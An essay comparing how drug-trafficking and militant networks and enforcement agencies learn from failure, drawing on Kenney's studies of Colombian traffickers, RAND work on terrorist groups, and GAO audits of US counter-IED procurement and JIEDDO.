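# How fast illicit networks and enforcement agencies learn from each other

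## What it means for an organization to learn

Drug traffickers and terrorist groups change their methods after arrests and failed operations, and the police and intelligence agencies that pursue them change theirs in turn. Kenney (2006), who studied Colombian smugglers, Islamist militants and the officials pursuing them, calls this competitive adaptation in *From Pablo to Osama*. Researchers disagree about which side adapts faster. Kenney attributes the survival of the Colombian drug trade partly to the traffickers' ability to learn from experience, and much writing on international security holds that loosely connected groups generally learn faster than governments. *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, 2008) argues that this pessimism is premature because it overlooks the weaknesses of a loose structure. The disagreement is partly about evidence and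 partly about what counts as learning, and the second question should be settled first.

### Learning, change and selection

The usual starting point is *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on firms and public offices, which describes organizations as learning "by encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A routine in this sense is any settled way of doing things, whether a rule, a procedure, a technology, or the shared beliefs that support these, and it does not depend on who carries it out. If a customs inspector misses a load of cocaine and resolves to look harder next time, only that inspector has learned something. The office learns when it rewrites its search checklist, because new recruits can then apply the lesson without knowing about the missed load, even after everyone who remembers it has retired.

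Under this definition, an organization can learn a lesson that is wrong. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases in which people feel sure that experience has taught them something but are wrong about the causes. This happens easily when nearly everything succeeds or nearly everything fails. For example, a smuggler whose loads get through forty-nine times in fifty will credit his precautions, including those that had no effect.

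*Aptitude for Destruction Volume I* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005), a study of terrorist groups for RAND, an American research organization, defines learning more narrowly. It counts a change as learning only if the change lasts and benefits the group, and if someone in the group acted deliberately at some point to bring it about. This suits an analyst who wants to know how dangerous a group may become. It is less useful for judging a contest, because it makes the claim that groups that learn do better true almost by definition. The wider definition leaves that claim open, since a group may also be quick to learn bad habits.

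Under either definition, a changed practice is not proof of learning. A group may drop a method because a new leader dislikes it or because one faction has won an internal quarrel. Kenney (2008) makes this point in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* against scholars who treat every new method of attack as a lesson learned. The population of groups can also change while every group in it stays the same. Suppose that ten crews smuggle cocaine into a country, six by road and four by sea, and the police arrest all six road crews. The next year every load comes by sea, although the four surviving crews are doing exactly what they did before. To the police, this selection looks like rapid adaptation by the traffickers. Levitt and March distinguish theories of selection from theories of learning, but concede that the two processes are sometimes too entangled in practice to separate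 cleanly. Inferring learning from the methods of the crews still at large therefore requires ruling out selection.

### From a seized shipment to a new routine

RAND divides learning into four steps: a group acquires information, interprets it, distributes it among its members and stores it. Kenney lists three: people acting for the group gather information, share it and apply it. Kenney's list omits interpretation and storage but makes application a separate step, so the two lists together give five operations. The loss of a single shipment can lead both a trafficking network and an enforcement agency to carry out all five.

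Suppose customs officers at a port find cocaine behind a false wall in a container. The smugglers first have to find out, which they may do when the container does not arrive, the driver does not answer the phone, or perhaps a newspaper prints a photograph. Then they have to decide what went wrong. This is harder, because an informer, a new scanner, a clumsy weld or a lucky search could each explain the missing container, and each calls for a different remedy. If they settle on the weld, they have to tell whoever builds the false walls and any other crew that uses them. They apply the lesson when they send the next load behind a better wall or by some other means. They have stored it if, a year later, a newcomer who never heard of the seizure avoids the same mistake.

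The officers face a similar task, but they start with more evidence, since they hold the container, its papers and possibly the driver. They must decide whether the method is one crew's trick or in general use. A bulletin spreads the finding to other ports, where inspectors begin to measure the inside of containers, and in time the measurement enters the training manual. But the officers learn mainly from the loads they catch, whereas the smugglers hear about every load, lost or delivered.

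A false wall that worked for years stops working once the inspectors start measuring, even if it is built as well as before. Levitt and March argue that when competitors are all learning, the same routine can produce different results at different times, because each organization's outcomes depend on what the others do, so neither side can count on a lesson staying true. RAND describes a central goal of counterterrorism as changing a group's surroundings until what the group knows is obsolete.

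The steps need not come in a fixed order or involve the same people. The main example in the RAND study is the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland and began building its own mortars when the security forces strengthened their bases. The crews that fired the mortars could judge their own operations and improve their tactics without telling anyone. When a shell failed to explode, or exploded in the tube and killed the crew, someone presumably had to report the details to the group's engineers, who could change the design.

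Interpretation is the step that outsiders know least about. RAND found little in the open literature on how members of the five groups it examined judged success and failure. It chose those groups for their reputation for innovation, so the study shows how good learners learn but cannot show how common they are. Kenney, who interviewed nearly ninety officials, activists, militants and researchers in Britain and Spain in 2007, was less impressed. He found that some Islamist militants learn, but not particularly well, and his informants rated many of them below PIRA. He chose interviewees for what they knew and did not claim that they were typical. Much of the difference between the two studies' conclusions may be due to which groups each examined.

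### Networks and hierarchies

How fast a lesson spreads depends on who talks to whom. A hierarchy, such as a police force or customs service, has a chain of command, formal rules and an authority that settles disputes. A network, in the definition that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones adopt, consists of two or more actors who deal with one another repeatedly over time and have no legitimate authority above them to settle their disputes. These lasting relationships distinguish a network from a market. Members coordinate by agreement and rely on trust and reputation instead of formal rules. An illicit network is one whose members cooperate in crime or political violence.

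The boundary is not sharp. A member with very many connections can become almost a boss. But people lower down in a network can deal with several such members, and directly with one another, and no single authority manages the whole network.

Networks differ among themselves in shape. In a chain, people, goods or information pass along a line of contacts, each of whom deals only with the neighbours on either side. In a hub-and-spoke network everyone deals with one central member and reaches the others through that member. In an all-channel network everyone is in touch with everyone else. For a network of ten people, simple counting gives these figures:

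| Form | Links among the ten | Most steps a message needs | Other members whom one captured person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Hub-and-spoke | 9 | 2 | 1, or all 9 if the hub is caught |
| All-channel | 45 | 1 | 9 |

The argument that networks are fast relies on the third column, and it is fair for the all-channel form. It holds that information in a hierarchy has to pass through a central office, where it queues and loses local detail, while in a decentralized network it goes straight to the people who can use it. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones report that terrorist and criminal networks tend to be chains or hubs with spokes, and the last column suggests why. Their members practise compartmentation, keeping one another ignorant so that one arrest exposes few people. As a result, communication from one end of a chain to the other is slow, and a hub-and-spoke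 network has a bottleneck at its hub, as a hierarchy does at its central office.

### What there is to learn

Lessons also differ in depth. Organization theorists call it single-loop learning when a group changes its tactics but keeps its goals and assumptions, and double-loop learning when it changes the goals and assumptions themselves. Moving to another border crossing after a seizure is single-loop learning for a smuggler, while concluding that smuggling no longer pays and taking up extortion is double-loop learning. The militants Kenney studied mostly did single-loop learning, by changing how they communicated or switching from well-guarded targets to unguarded ones.

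A large change is not necessarily a double-loop one. PIRA's adoption of the mortar was what RAND calls discontinuous change, a new activity rather than an improvement to an old one, but the group's aims and enemy stayed the same. Double-loop learning is hard for legal organizations too. Events usually fit several interpretations, and Levitt and March observe that a policy's advocates tend to conclude from its failure that it wasn't pursued vigorously enough. That reasoning can lead an agency to keep adding patrols, or a guerrilla movement to keep planting bombs, for a long time.

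Kenney also uses two Greek words to distinguish knowledge by how people acquire it. Techne is technical knowledge that can be written down and taught step by step. Mētis is practical skill and local judgement, which people gain only by doing. Someone can learn the tides on a stretch of coast from a table, which is techne, but needs mētis to tell from the way a patrol boat moves that its crew is heading home for the night. Techne applies everywhere, since chemicals react the same way in Madrid as in Waziristan, but mētis is tied to a place, so a veteran of the Afghan mountains may be bad at evading the London police. RAND draws nearly the same contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge. Kenney prefers his own terms because "tacit" means only that the knowledge is hard to write down, and omits the improvisation and cunning that people need against an opponent.

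PIRA needed both technical knowledge and practice. It reportedly took its first mortar designs from military reference books, but its early mortars still threw shells far off course, some of them into residential areas and schools. Education is no substitute for practice either. In the summer of 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried to attack London's West End and Glasgow airport with cars full of gas canisters, petrol and nails, but the car bombs failed. The group's intention was clear, and Kenney attributes the failure to a lack of experience and expertise.

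Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s, which Levitt and March summarize, measured how labour costs fall with practice. They found that the labour cost of the *n*th airframe roughly follows *C*ₙ = *C*₁*n*⁻ᵃ, where *C*₁ is the labour cost of the first and *a* is a constant. Every doubling of the number built therefore cuts the cost by the same proportion. Most later studies found that accumulated output mattered more than the passage of time. If something similar holds for crime, a smuggler who sends a load every week has a great advantage over a cell that attacks once. Kenney observes that Islamist militants in Europe carried out single attacks, while PIRA and the Basque separatists fought long campaigns.

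### Four meanings of learning speed

The claim that networks learn faster than agencies may be about any of four things: noticing that a method has failed, choosing a response, spreading it through the group, and keeping it after members leave. A group can be good at one and poor at another. For example, a crew of five may change its route in a morning but forget the reason once two of them are in prison, while a customs service may take a year to issue a circular and then follow it for thirty years.

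Some failures are obvious. On Christmas Eve 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in Southeast Asia, set 38 bombs, and almost half did not go off. RAND reports that its later bombs were much more reliable. Enforcement agencies often have less clear evidence of whether they are succeeding. When seizures at a port fall, smugglers may have given up or found a better hiding place, and the seizure figures look the same in either case.

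An organization can choose a response quickly when the cause of a failure is obvious. Radical environmentalists in the United States drove metal spikes into trees to make logging dangerous, and when their opponents brought metal detectors, they switched to spikes made of other materials. When the cause is unclear, acting quickly can be a mistake. According to Levitt and March, organizations that make frequent small changes tend to alter the situation before they have understood it, so their changes amount to random drift. They also report that an organization is more likely to settle on an inferior method if it switches between methods quickly, and less likely to if it improves quickly at a new one.

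Spreading the response brings back the problem of exposure. Parts of the same environmentalist movement published their manuals openly, some on the internet, so both sympathizers and the police could read them. A compartmented conspiracy hides more from the police, but also from members who could have used the lesson.

PIRA lost knowledge after one arrest but kept it after another. It relied on an American engineer to develop an anti-aircraft missile, and it lost the early results when the police arrested him. In 1987 the authorities captured its director of engineering, Gabriel Cleary, but the group went on producing better mortars during his five years in prison, evidently because other people knew what he knew. Written instructions help, but they do not guarantee that anyone will use them. Levitt and March note that organizations struggle to retrieve knowledge and skills that are old and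 no longer used.

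## Why flat trafficking networks are said to adapt faster

The claim that networks adapt faster than hierarchies began in the study of lawful business. Powell's *Neither Market Nor Hierarchy* (1990) treated the network as a distinct form of economic organization, alongside the market and the hierarchical firm. Its examples come from craft and high-technology industries, regional economies, and fields in which single companies had once handled every stage of production. In a passage that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones quote, Powell remarks that the most useful information seldom comes down a chain of command, and that people get it from someone they have dealt with before and found reliable.

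John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt applied the idea to conflict. *Networks and Netwars*, a collection they edited for RAND in 2001, covers terrorists, criminals and militant activists together. Ronfeldt knew Powell's work well. In a comment reproduced on the P2P Foundation wiki page *Forms of Economic Organization*, he calls Powell's table comparing markets, hierarchies and networks a classic. He takes from the table that networks are nimble, and from Powell's text that they may excel at gathering and processing information. By 2008, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, the saying that it takes a network to fight a network was gaining acceptance among academics and security officials.

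### The advantages claimed for networks

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones collected the arguments in this literature for the claim that flat networks adapt faster, which they doubt. An invented case illustrates the arguments. A coastguard stops a smuggler's boat, and the skipper's cousin tells the other crews that evening. Because they trust him, they also discuss what gave the boat away, whereas an official who receives a report may just forward it. The next skipper can try another landing place without asking permission. If that fails, the group loses a cargo but has no expensive facilities or specialized department to write off. Such investments tend to tie a hierarchy to its existing methods. If a skipper proves unreliable, the organizer hires someone else who can do the same job.

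Flat trafficking networks are said to adapt faster because information passes through few people, local groups make their own decisions, members can try new methods with little to lose, and lost links can be replaced. Researchers add that such a network can grow by taking in a new group whenever it needs a skill it lacks, and can move to another region because it owns few fixed installations.

Only some of these advantages concern learning. If police arrest a driver and the organizer hires another to take the same road in the same kind of car, the network has recovered without learning anything. Replaceable links may keep it in business long enough to learn, but they also reduce its need to. Short paths, autonomy and low-risk trials bear more directly on speed, and each depends on people being free to talk and to act. Powell's firms had that freedom, but a smuggler cannot advertise for partners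 or compare notes at a trade fair. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones complain that scholars of international relations adopted the reasoning about firms without significant revision.

The evidence from firms is also narrower than its use in security studies suggests. Uzzi (1996) found that clothing companies organized in networks were more likely to survive than those that kept their partners at arm's length, although the benefit of close ties reversed beyond a certain threshold. Because the study compares networks with markets and measures survival, it does not show that networks learn faster than bureaucracies, which is the comparison that matters for police and smugglers.

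### Kenney's explanation of the Colombian trade

Kenney (1999), in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, asked why the Colombian government could not reduce drug production at home when its opponents were presumably much weaker. Other writers blamed scarce resources or state corruption. Kenney thought these explanations incomplete because they left out the traffickers, who had proved inventive and ready to change. Kenney makes the same case in Spanish in *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, with interviews from as late as May 2000 and figures showing that cocaine production rose even as eradication increased. The US government estimated Colombian production at 35 tonnes in 1987, 60 tonnes in 1992 and 165 tonnes in 1998. Government crews destroyed 19,000 hectares of coca in 1997 alone, compared with 5,714 hectares in the whole period from 1986 to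 1993.

Kenney's explanation starts from a mismatch between the result an organization expected and the one it got. After a seizure, for example, traffickers look for information, then try alternatives and keep those that work. Kenney argues that how well an organization does this depends on how hostile its surroundings are, how readily it can store and retrieve information, and how many levels of command it has. Hostile surroundings encourage a quick response because a slow one may be fatal. With fewer levels of command, a report passes through fewer people who could garble or suppress it. Kenney concludes that flat organizations can select and retain successful changes more quickly. He derives this from organization theory and uses the Colombian cases to illustrate it.

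In *From Pablo to Osama*, Kenney writes that trafficking enterprises were flat, and that even the largest typically had no more than three or four levels of management, from the leaders in Colombia down to the workers in an American stash house. In a chain of small independent groups, each group often had one boss and no other managers. Kenney rejects the popular picture of "cartels" that controlled production and fixed prices. A former broker he calls Néstor told him in a federal prison in Florida that the trade consisted of small groups of friends and relatives who worked through their contacts.

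Local autonomy varied a good deal between enterprises with similar structures. Arturo, who ran a distribution cell in the United States, told Kenney that he decided whom to sell to, which houses to rent and what price to accept. He said he also flew to Colombia every week or ten days to discuss problems with one of the network's leaders. Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, who led one of the largest networks in Cali, reportedly managed everything himself, down to the hiding place inside a particular shipment. His enterprise had few levels of management, but its decisions still had to go through him. This required constant telephone calls, which American investigators recorded and prosecutors used to convict his subordinates.

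### How the traffickers followed the police

Traffickers can respond to enforcement only if they know what the enforcers are doing, and the large Colombian groups spent heavily on finding out. Kenney reports that they paid officials for information about court cases, planned raids and even diplomatic correspondence. The Cali group also had a network of taxi drivers who reported suspicious police movements.

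The same groups studied operations that had succeeded against them. According to a *Washington Post* report that Kenney cites, the Cali leaders had their American lawyers read large numbers of court cases to find out how the authorities had seized shipments and caught the people handling them. American prosecutors have to present their evidence in court, so the defendants' employers learned something about police methods from each conviction. Green Ice, a two-year investigation of a cocaine network linking Colombians and Sicilians, led to many arrests. The Cali leaders then jointly paid for a counterintelligence unit, whose staff included financial experts and former police personnel, to work out how the investigators had got into the group's finances and keep them from doing so again.

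Gathering information did not guarantee that it would arrive in time. Two writers reported that Rodríguez Orejuela's organization kept records of the vehicles and number plates of the Search Bloc, the special force hunting traffickers in Cali, and used these records to watch the force's movements. But Carlos Alfonso Velásquez, a retired colonel who had led the Search Bloc in Cali, told Kenney that the organization got the information too late to use it. His remark is one man's recollection, and he had reason to play down a leak from his own unit. Still, it is one of the few statements in the article about whether traffickers learned something in time to use it.

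The groups also wrote down what they had learned. After a court sentenced Rodríguez Orejuela, police found in his cell a seventeen-page report on how to carry out a smuggling flight. An American official described a manual for the group's employees in the United States on how to pass for ordinary suburban families. But written records could also help the police. When officers captured Rodríguez Orejuela, they found documents listing payments to prominent Colombians. These documents strengthened a series of prosecutions that sent several politicians to prison.

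### From a seizure in 1981 to a new method

The most detailed example of adaptation in Kenney's article comes from Max Mermelstein, an American who coordinated shipments for the Medellín group. Late in 1981, US authorities intercepted one of his aircraft as it entered American airspace. The pilots stayed ahead of them for several hours, dumped the cocaine in the Gulf of Mexico, and then had to land at Tampa. The authorities found no drugs and eventually released the pilots, but the group had lost cargo worth several million dollars, and Mermelstein had to explain the loss to his superior, Jorge Luis Ochoa.

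In Mermelstein's account of their conversation, the two men drew three lessons from one event. Ochoa said they should have kept to their usual aircraft. He also resolved never again to send cocaine flights through Florida in December, and Mermelstein says they never did while he worked there. Mermelstein had noticed that the packages floated. If cocaine could survive in the sea, an aircraft could drop it there for boats to collect and would not have to land in the United States with drugs on board.

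Mermelstein's crew made many practice drops with a harmless substitute until they found packaging that withstood the impact and kept the water out. They then had to explain the technique to the people who packed the cocaine in Colombia, who needed further and more expensive trials to get it right, evidently because instructions were not enough without mētis. Once deliveries began to succeed, the group made the method routine. US authorities arrested Mermelstein in 1985, but the Medellín group kept using sea drops, and other traffickers adopted them. Kenney could not establish how the method reached these traffickers, but thought word of mouth more likely than a manual. He found signs that some groups were still using it in about 2000.

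This episode is good evidence that a trafficking group could learn in the full sense, because its members interpreted a failure, tested a remedy, taught it to colleagues in another country and kept using it after its inventor had gone. It is much weaker evidence that the group learned quickly. Kenney dates the loss and Mermelstein's arrest, by which time the method was in use, but not the first trial or the first successful delivery. The group could have taken a few months to recover, or more than three years. Kenney also doesn't say when the US agencies first noticed the sea drops or how long they took to respond, so their response time can't be compared with the group's recovery time.

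One interception is weak evidence for a rule to avoid all of December, and nothing in the conversation explains why December would have been more dangerous than November. Ochoa may have known something that Mermelstein left out. Otherwise, the rule looks like what Levitt and March call superstitious learning. The group adopted it faster than the sea drops because it needed no trials.

The story also depends on a single witness, Mermelstein, who had an interest in how it sounded. After his arrest he became a government informant, testified against former colleagues and, in 1990, published a memoir written with two journalists. The memoir portrays him as the man who saw an opportunity in a disaster. Kenney refers readers to a critical review of the book but still follows the memoir's account.

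### Smaller groups after the large ones fell

By the late 1990s the leaders of the large Medellín and Cali organizations were in prison or dead. Hundreds of smaller enterprises had replaced those organizations, many with ten to fifteen members and a single speciality, such as refining cocaine or moving it within Colombia. The director of Colombia's National Police put their number at 350 to 400, and a report prepared for the United Nations counted 438. Many leaders of the smaller enterprises had been junior employees or middle managers in the older organizations.

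Kenney regards this fragmentation as double-loop learning. Drawing on interviews with Colombian and American intelligence officials, he argues that the survivors saw that the old organizations had grown too large and their leaders too visible. They now put survival ahead of profit, so they stayed small and left shipment to the United States to others, chiefly Mexican groups, although this meant giving up much of the potential profit. Kenney says that because the new groups had fewer levels of management and shared information by word of mouth, they tended to process information, and to select and keep improvements, faster than the old ones. By breaking up the large organizations, the government had thus produced more adaptable opponents.

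This passage compares new traffickers with old ones and doesn't claim that either learned faster than the police. It relies on how the new groups were organized, since Kenney gives no case in which a small group made a change faster than a large one would have. He also says that being able to store information helps an organization learn. The small groups kept fewer written records, so they may have both passed on and lost lessons more quickly.

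The fragmentation could also have a simpler explanation. If the police remove the head of a large enterprise, the people who worked for him may carry on in smaller groups because nobody is left to coordinate them. Trafficking then becomes flatter without anyone having decided that flat is better. Kenney's informants said the survivors had drawn a deliberate lesson, but most of the informants were officials reporting on other people's motives. The change of goals is doubtful too. Kenney writes in his book that trafficking networks generally, including the large ones, put great weight on managing risk even when it cost them profit. If the large networks already did so, the small groups may have been pursuing an old aim by new means, which would be single-loop learning.

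### Which side has which advantage

*From Pablo to Osama* extends the comparison to the agencies. In competitive adaptation, each side's success is a mismatch for the other, which then looks for a remedy. Romero Cevallos (2010), in a review of the book, sets out the advantages that Kenney assigns to each side:

| | Traffickers | Enforcement agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed to act | Less, since they have the initiative | More |
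| Sharing what they learn | Harder, because of compartmentation | Wider and easier |
| Decisions | Quick, through short and flat structures | Very slow, through a bureaucracy bound by law and procedure |
| Force and resources | Less | More |

The traffickers had an advantage in information because they needed to know less than the agencies, not because they knew more. A smuggler has to find one route that nobody is watching, while an agency has to find his shipment among all the lawful traffic on every route. This would hold even if both sides had the same structure. A smuggling enterprise with ten levels of management would still choose the day and place of a shipment, and a police unit with only two levels would still have to work them out.

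A small crew that makes one serious mistake may go to prison, while an agency that misses a hundred shipments keeps its staff and probably its budget. The threat of force gives the crew a strong incentive to learn quickly, as Kenney's argument about hostile surroundings implies, but an agency that uses force can also end the crew's learning. A slow agency can therefore defeat a particular crew while the trade continues.

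According to Romero Cevallos, Kenney thinks traffickers are better at making decisions and agencies are better at collecting and sharing what they know. These are separate parts of learning, so together they don't show which side is faster overall. Some readers took a stronger message from the book. In one endorsement that the publisher prints with it, drug cartels and terrorist groups are said to have an ability to learn, adapt and move quickly that "surpasses ours". Kenney's own claim is that learning partly explains why the trade survives, which could be true even if the agencies learned just as fast.

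### How far the evidence supports the claim

Nobody appears to have used the same measure to compare how quickly traffickers and agencies respond effectively when a method fails or a new one appears. The evidence for speed is mainly people's recollections, which traffickers and officials have different reasons to slant. Former traffickers may exaggerate their ingenuity, and those in prison have a failure to explain. Officials may prefer to believe they lost to a brilliant opponent rather than an ordinary one. Kenney points out that the myth of the all-powerful cartel helped law enforcers who wanted larger budgets, and the image of the endlessly adaptable trafficker could help them just as much.

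The cases also fit the theory less well than they first appear to. The sea drops, the lawyers, the counterintelligence unit and the manuals all came from the Medellín and Cali groups. In the Spanish article, Kenney presents these groups as vertically organized and increasingly centralized, with one to two hundred full-time employees in each core organization. His later book describes them instead as networks with a core and several outlying cells, but they are still the more centralized of the two types he distinguishes. His best examples of learning therefore come from the less flat part of the trade. These groups had money, and a group that can absorb a loss of several million dollars and pay for repeated trials has an advantage in learning that doesn't depend on how many managers it has. A core leadership could also commission a study of past failures and apply the results to several cells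 at once.

Changes in the trade as a whole are also a poor measure of how fast traffickers adapt. Kenney notes that cocaine prices in the United States fell between the 1980s and the early 1990s while traffickers changed their routes and vehicles, and he attributes the fall at least partly to abundant Colombian supply. But supply can stay abundant without much learning if traffickers are easy to replace. The head of a Colombian police unit told Kenney that five or six couriers were competing for every trip. Homero, who had started as a courier, was promoted when his employers needed someone they could trust in the United States. He explained that such openings arise when a colleague goes to prison or quits.

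Some changes had little to do with the police. Traffickers moved into heroin because it earned more than cocaine, and into Europe because the American market was saturated, although Europe's weaker enforcement probably attracted them too. Pressure from the authorities could even make the business more efficient. When governments restricted a chemical used in processing, some producers switched to a substitute that raised their yield by 10 to 15 percent, according to a study that Kenney cites. The producers adapted successfully, but the higher yield does not show how quickly they found the substitute.

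In 2000 the Colombian government was planning a military and eradication campaign under Plan Colombia in Putumayo, then a centre of coca growing. Kenney also predicted that traffickers and guerrillas would adjust, and that production would move to other parts of Colombia and to Ecuador. Such a move would be consistent with his theory, but selection could also produce it, if growers in Putumayo gave up and others elsewhere expanded to meet the demand.

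Kenney himself qualifies the case for flat networks. He writes that chains of independent groups may take longer than networks with a core to recover when the police break a link, because nobody is responsible for coordinating a repair. A core group often has several transporters and money launderers under contract and can shift work from one to another. In a chain, the groups on either side of the broken link have to find each other, or find a substitute, and agree on terms before the drugs move again. The compensating advantage of a chain is that it has no leader whose capture would cripple the whole network.

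## How enforcement agencies learn, and what slows them

In Kenney's comparison, agencies have more resources than traffickers and share information more easily, but they are slow to decide. Some of the delay is waste, and some of it protects the agency or the public from mistakes. Separating the two requires knowing which steps take the time.

### From a field report to a new practice

In the earlier example of cocaine hidden behind a false wall in a container, the smugglers only have to build a different wall, while the agency has to go through several steps to change its inspections. The officers' report joins all the others from that week, and an analyst may want several more cases before calling the method common. Lawyers consider whether inspectors may open every container of that type or only those they have reason to suspect. If the new check needs a scanner, a manager has to find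 the money, perhaps in the following year's budget, and a purchasing office has to choose a supplier. Trainers then add the scanner to their courses, and inspectors have to use it on a busy shift.

Auditors have timed the middle part of this process for the US military's urgent purchases for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 45 projects that began with a request from the field. Each request needed approval from a commander in the war zone, then the regional headquarters, and then the staff of the Joint Chiefs in Washington. One office then assigned a sponsor, and the sponsor chose an organization to do the work. That organization still had to obtain money, sign a contract and deliver the equipment.

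For the 21 projects that had delivered equipment, the median time from Washington's approval to the first delivery was 13 months. The full delay was longer, because this figure excludes the time before all three approvals were granted and the time after the first units received the equipment. An insurgent who changed his bomb design could often expect more than a year to pass before new equipment arrived to counter it, although troops could change their tactics sooner.

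In GAO's sample, products that already existed took a median of 13.5 months to arrive, compared with 11 months for projects that had to develop new technology. Reaching a contract took 9.5 months for the existing products and two months for the new technology. Once the contract was signed, the existing products arrived in about four months. According to GAO, this is because all four development projects built on work that had started before the request, while only three of the eight purchases of existing products did. The groups are small, and three of the development projects answered the same request. Still, it seems that agencies can lose more time choosing and paying for a remedy than making it.

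In 2010, GAO studied 23 urgent requests and found that trouble obtaining funds was the main cause of delay in 11 of them. One delivery of communications equipment to Afghanistan took 474 days, including 131 days spent settling which military service would pay. Congress had given the Pentagon a special power to fund urgent needs quickly, but the Pentagon had used it only four times since fiscal year 2005. There were also delays at the start of the process. The Army received almost 300 requests a month, and many of the officers who wrote and reviewed them had no training for the task.

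An agency may be slow to spread something that many of its own people already use. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker for the committee said US forces in Afghanistan had urgently requested a tool to analyse intelligence. Thirty units and agencies already had the tool, which was available off the shelf. Three months after the request, the committee's leaders wrote to the Pentagon to ask about it.

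### Delays that buy something

Some of the time in GAO's figures was spent finding mistakes. Troops needed a way to detect buried bombs that contained no metal, and testers tried two hand-held detectors, which both failed at first. The Army Research Laboratory fixed one, and the testing and selection contributed to a ten-month wait for funds. The tests were probably worth at least part of that wait, because a soldier who trusts a detector that misses bombs may be in more danger than one who walks carefully without a detector.

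The military kept Angel Fire, an airborne system for countering bombs, in use for more than 18 months although it did not meet the troops' needs. GAO found that the officials in charge of joint requests had no formal way to learn how well their solutions worked.

Competition between suppliers also takes time. In GAO's sample, officials awarded contracts sooner when they skipped competition or left terms such as the price to be settled later. GAO warned that these shortcuts could affect what the government paid. Price can still matter when soldiers are dying, because overpaying for one device leaves less money for others.

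A new method may be useless to police and customs officers if it fails legal review. If inspectors begin opening containers without proper authority, they may find more cocaine, but a judge may exclude it from the trial. The smugglers would then learn about the new check without anyone going to prison. Review also protects people whose containers or cars hold nothing illegal, who are usually the majority of those affected by a broad new search. Soldiers on a raid must obey the laws of war, but they do not normally have to prepare a case for a jury, so a military unit can act on a lesson sooner than a police force that learns equally well.

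Waiting can also spare an agency the random drift that Levitt and March found in organizations that change too often. But arguing about whose budget should pay doesn't correct any errors. Nobody benefited, either, when a project for hand-held devices to identify people at bases in Afghanistan had to deal with five contracting officers before it got a contract.

### Billions against homemade bombs

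In 2003 the US Army assigned twelve people to counter the homemade bombs, or improvised explosive devices, that insurgents were planting in Iraq. By 2006 the group had become the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), charged with leading all the Pentagon's work against the bombs. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), it grew to a staff of 3,100 and an annual budget of more than $4 billion. JIEDDO and its predecessors had spent nearly $14 billion by then, and Congress had provided JIEDDO with more than $18 billion by the end of the 2011 fiscal year. Neither figure includes the tens of billions of dollars the military spent on armoured vehicles to protect troops from the bombs.

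Radio jammers show why the contest was expensive. Insurgents often set off bombs by radio, using parts from toys, garage-door openers or mobile phones. A jammer on a passing vehicle keeps the signal from reaching the bomb. JIEDDO spent more than $2.3 billion on jamming and supplied over 37,000 jammers. But a bomb maker could switch to another frequency or type of trigger for very little money, and then the jammers had to change too. The Congressional Research Service's *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* also reports that insurgents adapted quickly to countermeasures.

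Jammers also made it hard for troops to learn from success. If a jammer worked, the troops might drive on without knowing that they had passed a bomb, which could still kill someone else. Insurgents watching the road would see that their bomb had failed. This is the opposite of a seizure at a port, where the officers have the better evidence.

Several experts urged the military early on to pursue the people who made and planted the bombs, and two RAND papers argued for this in 2005. The House committee describes the first attempts as erratic and slow to develop. In fiscal years 2007 and 2008, JIEDDO still devoted 56 percent of its funds to defeating the device and 30 percent to attacking the networks behind it.

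JIEDDO was also slower to start work than the other military organizations that sponsored urgent projects. These are GAO's median times for the 38 projects with enough data:

| Months after Washington's approval | JIEDDO (11 projects) | Other sponsors (27 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an organization to do the work | 7 | 1 |
| Money available | 10 | 2 |
| Contract signed | 12 | 5 |

Part of the six-month gap in the first row comes from when sponsors compared possible solutions. JIEDDO did this before choosing who would do the work, while other sponsors usually left it to the organization they had chosen. JIEDDO also received harder problems. One request was for a way to detect homemade explosives from a distance, and JIEDDO had to test whether this was possible before it could order anything. But its projects were still seven months behind when the contract was signed, and by then some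 of the other organizations had presumably done their comparisons too. The table does not separate the delay caused by difficult problems from the delay caused by poor management.

Auditors' main complaint was that JIEDDO did not know which of its projects worked. House investigators reached that conclusion in 2008. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes one measure they examined, in which JIEDDO counted it as a success that insurgents in Iraq had to use more and more bombs. The increase could mean that each bomb was doing less harm, which is presumably what JIEDDO had in mind, or that bombs were cheap and plentiful.

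GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) gives a worse example. At a general's request, a research institute compared bomb attacks in Iraq before and after JIEDDO introduced a measure that it expected to reduce them. Attacks had increased in the areas where the measure was used. JIEDDO officials told GAO that they had not analysed the data because it would not demonstrate effectiveness. The increase did not prove that the measure had failed, since commanders may have used it where attacks were already growing. Finding out why attacks had increased would have taught JIEDDO something whether or not the measure worked. An organization that examines only its successes is likely to credit them to measures that did not cause them.

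JIEDDO officials explained the poor data by saying that they could not establish a statistical link between their work and the trend in attacks, and that soldiers in a war zone had more urgent things to do than fill in forms. These real obstacles do not explain why JIEDDO also neglected its own rules. GAO examined 56 of JIEDDO's most expensive projects. JIEDDO had exempted 26 of them from its review process by classifying them as overhead, and 22 of the other 30 did not follow all the required steps. In one case, JIEDDO committed $28.7 million about a month before the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the project. This saved about a month but removed the chance for outsiders to object before the money went out.

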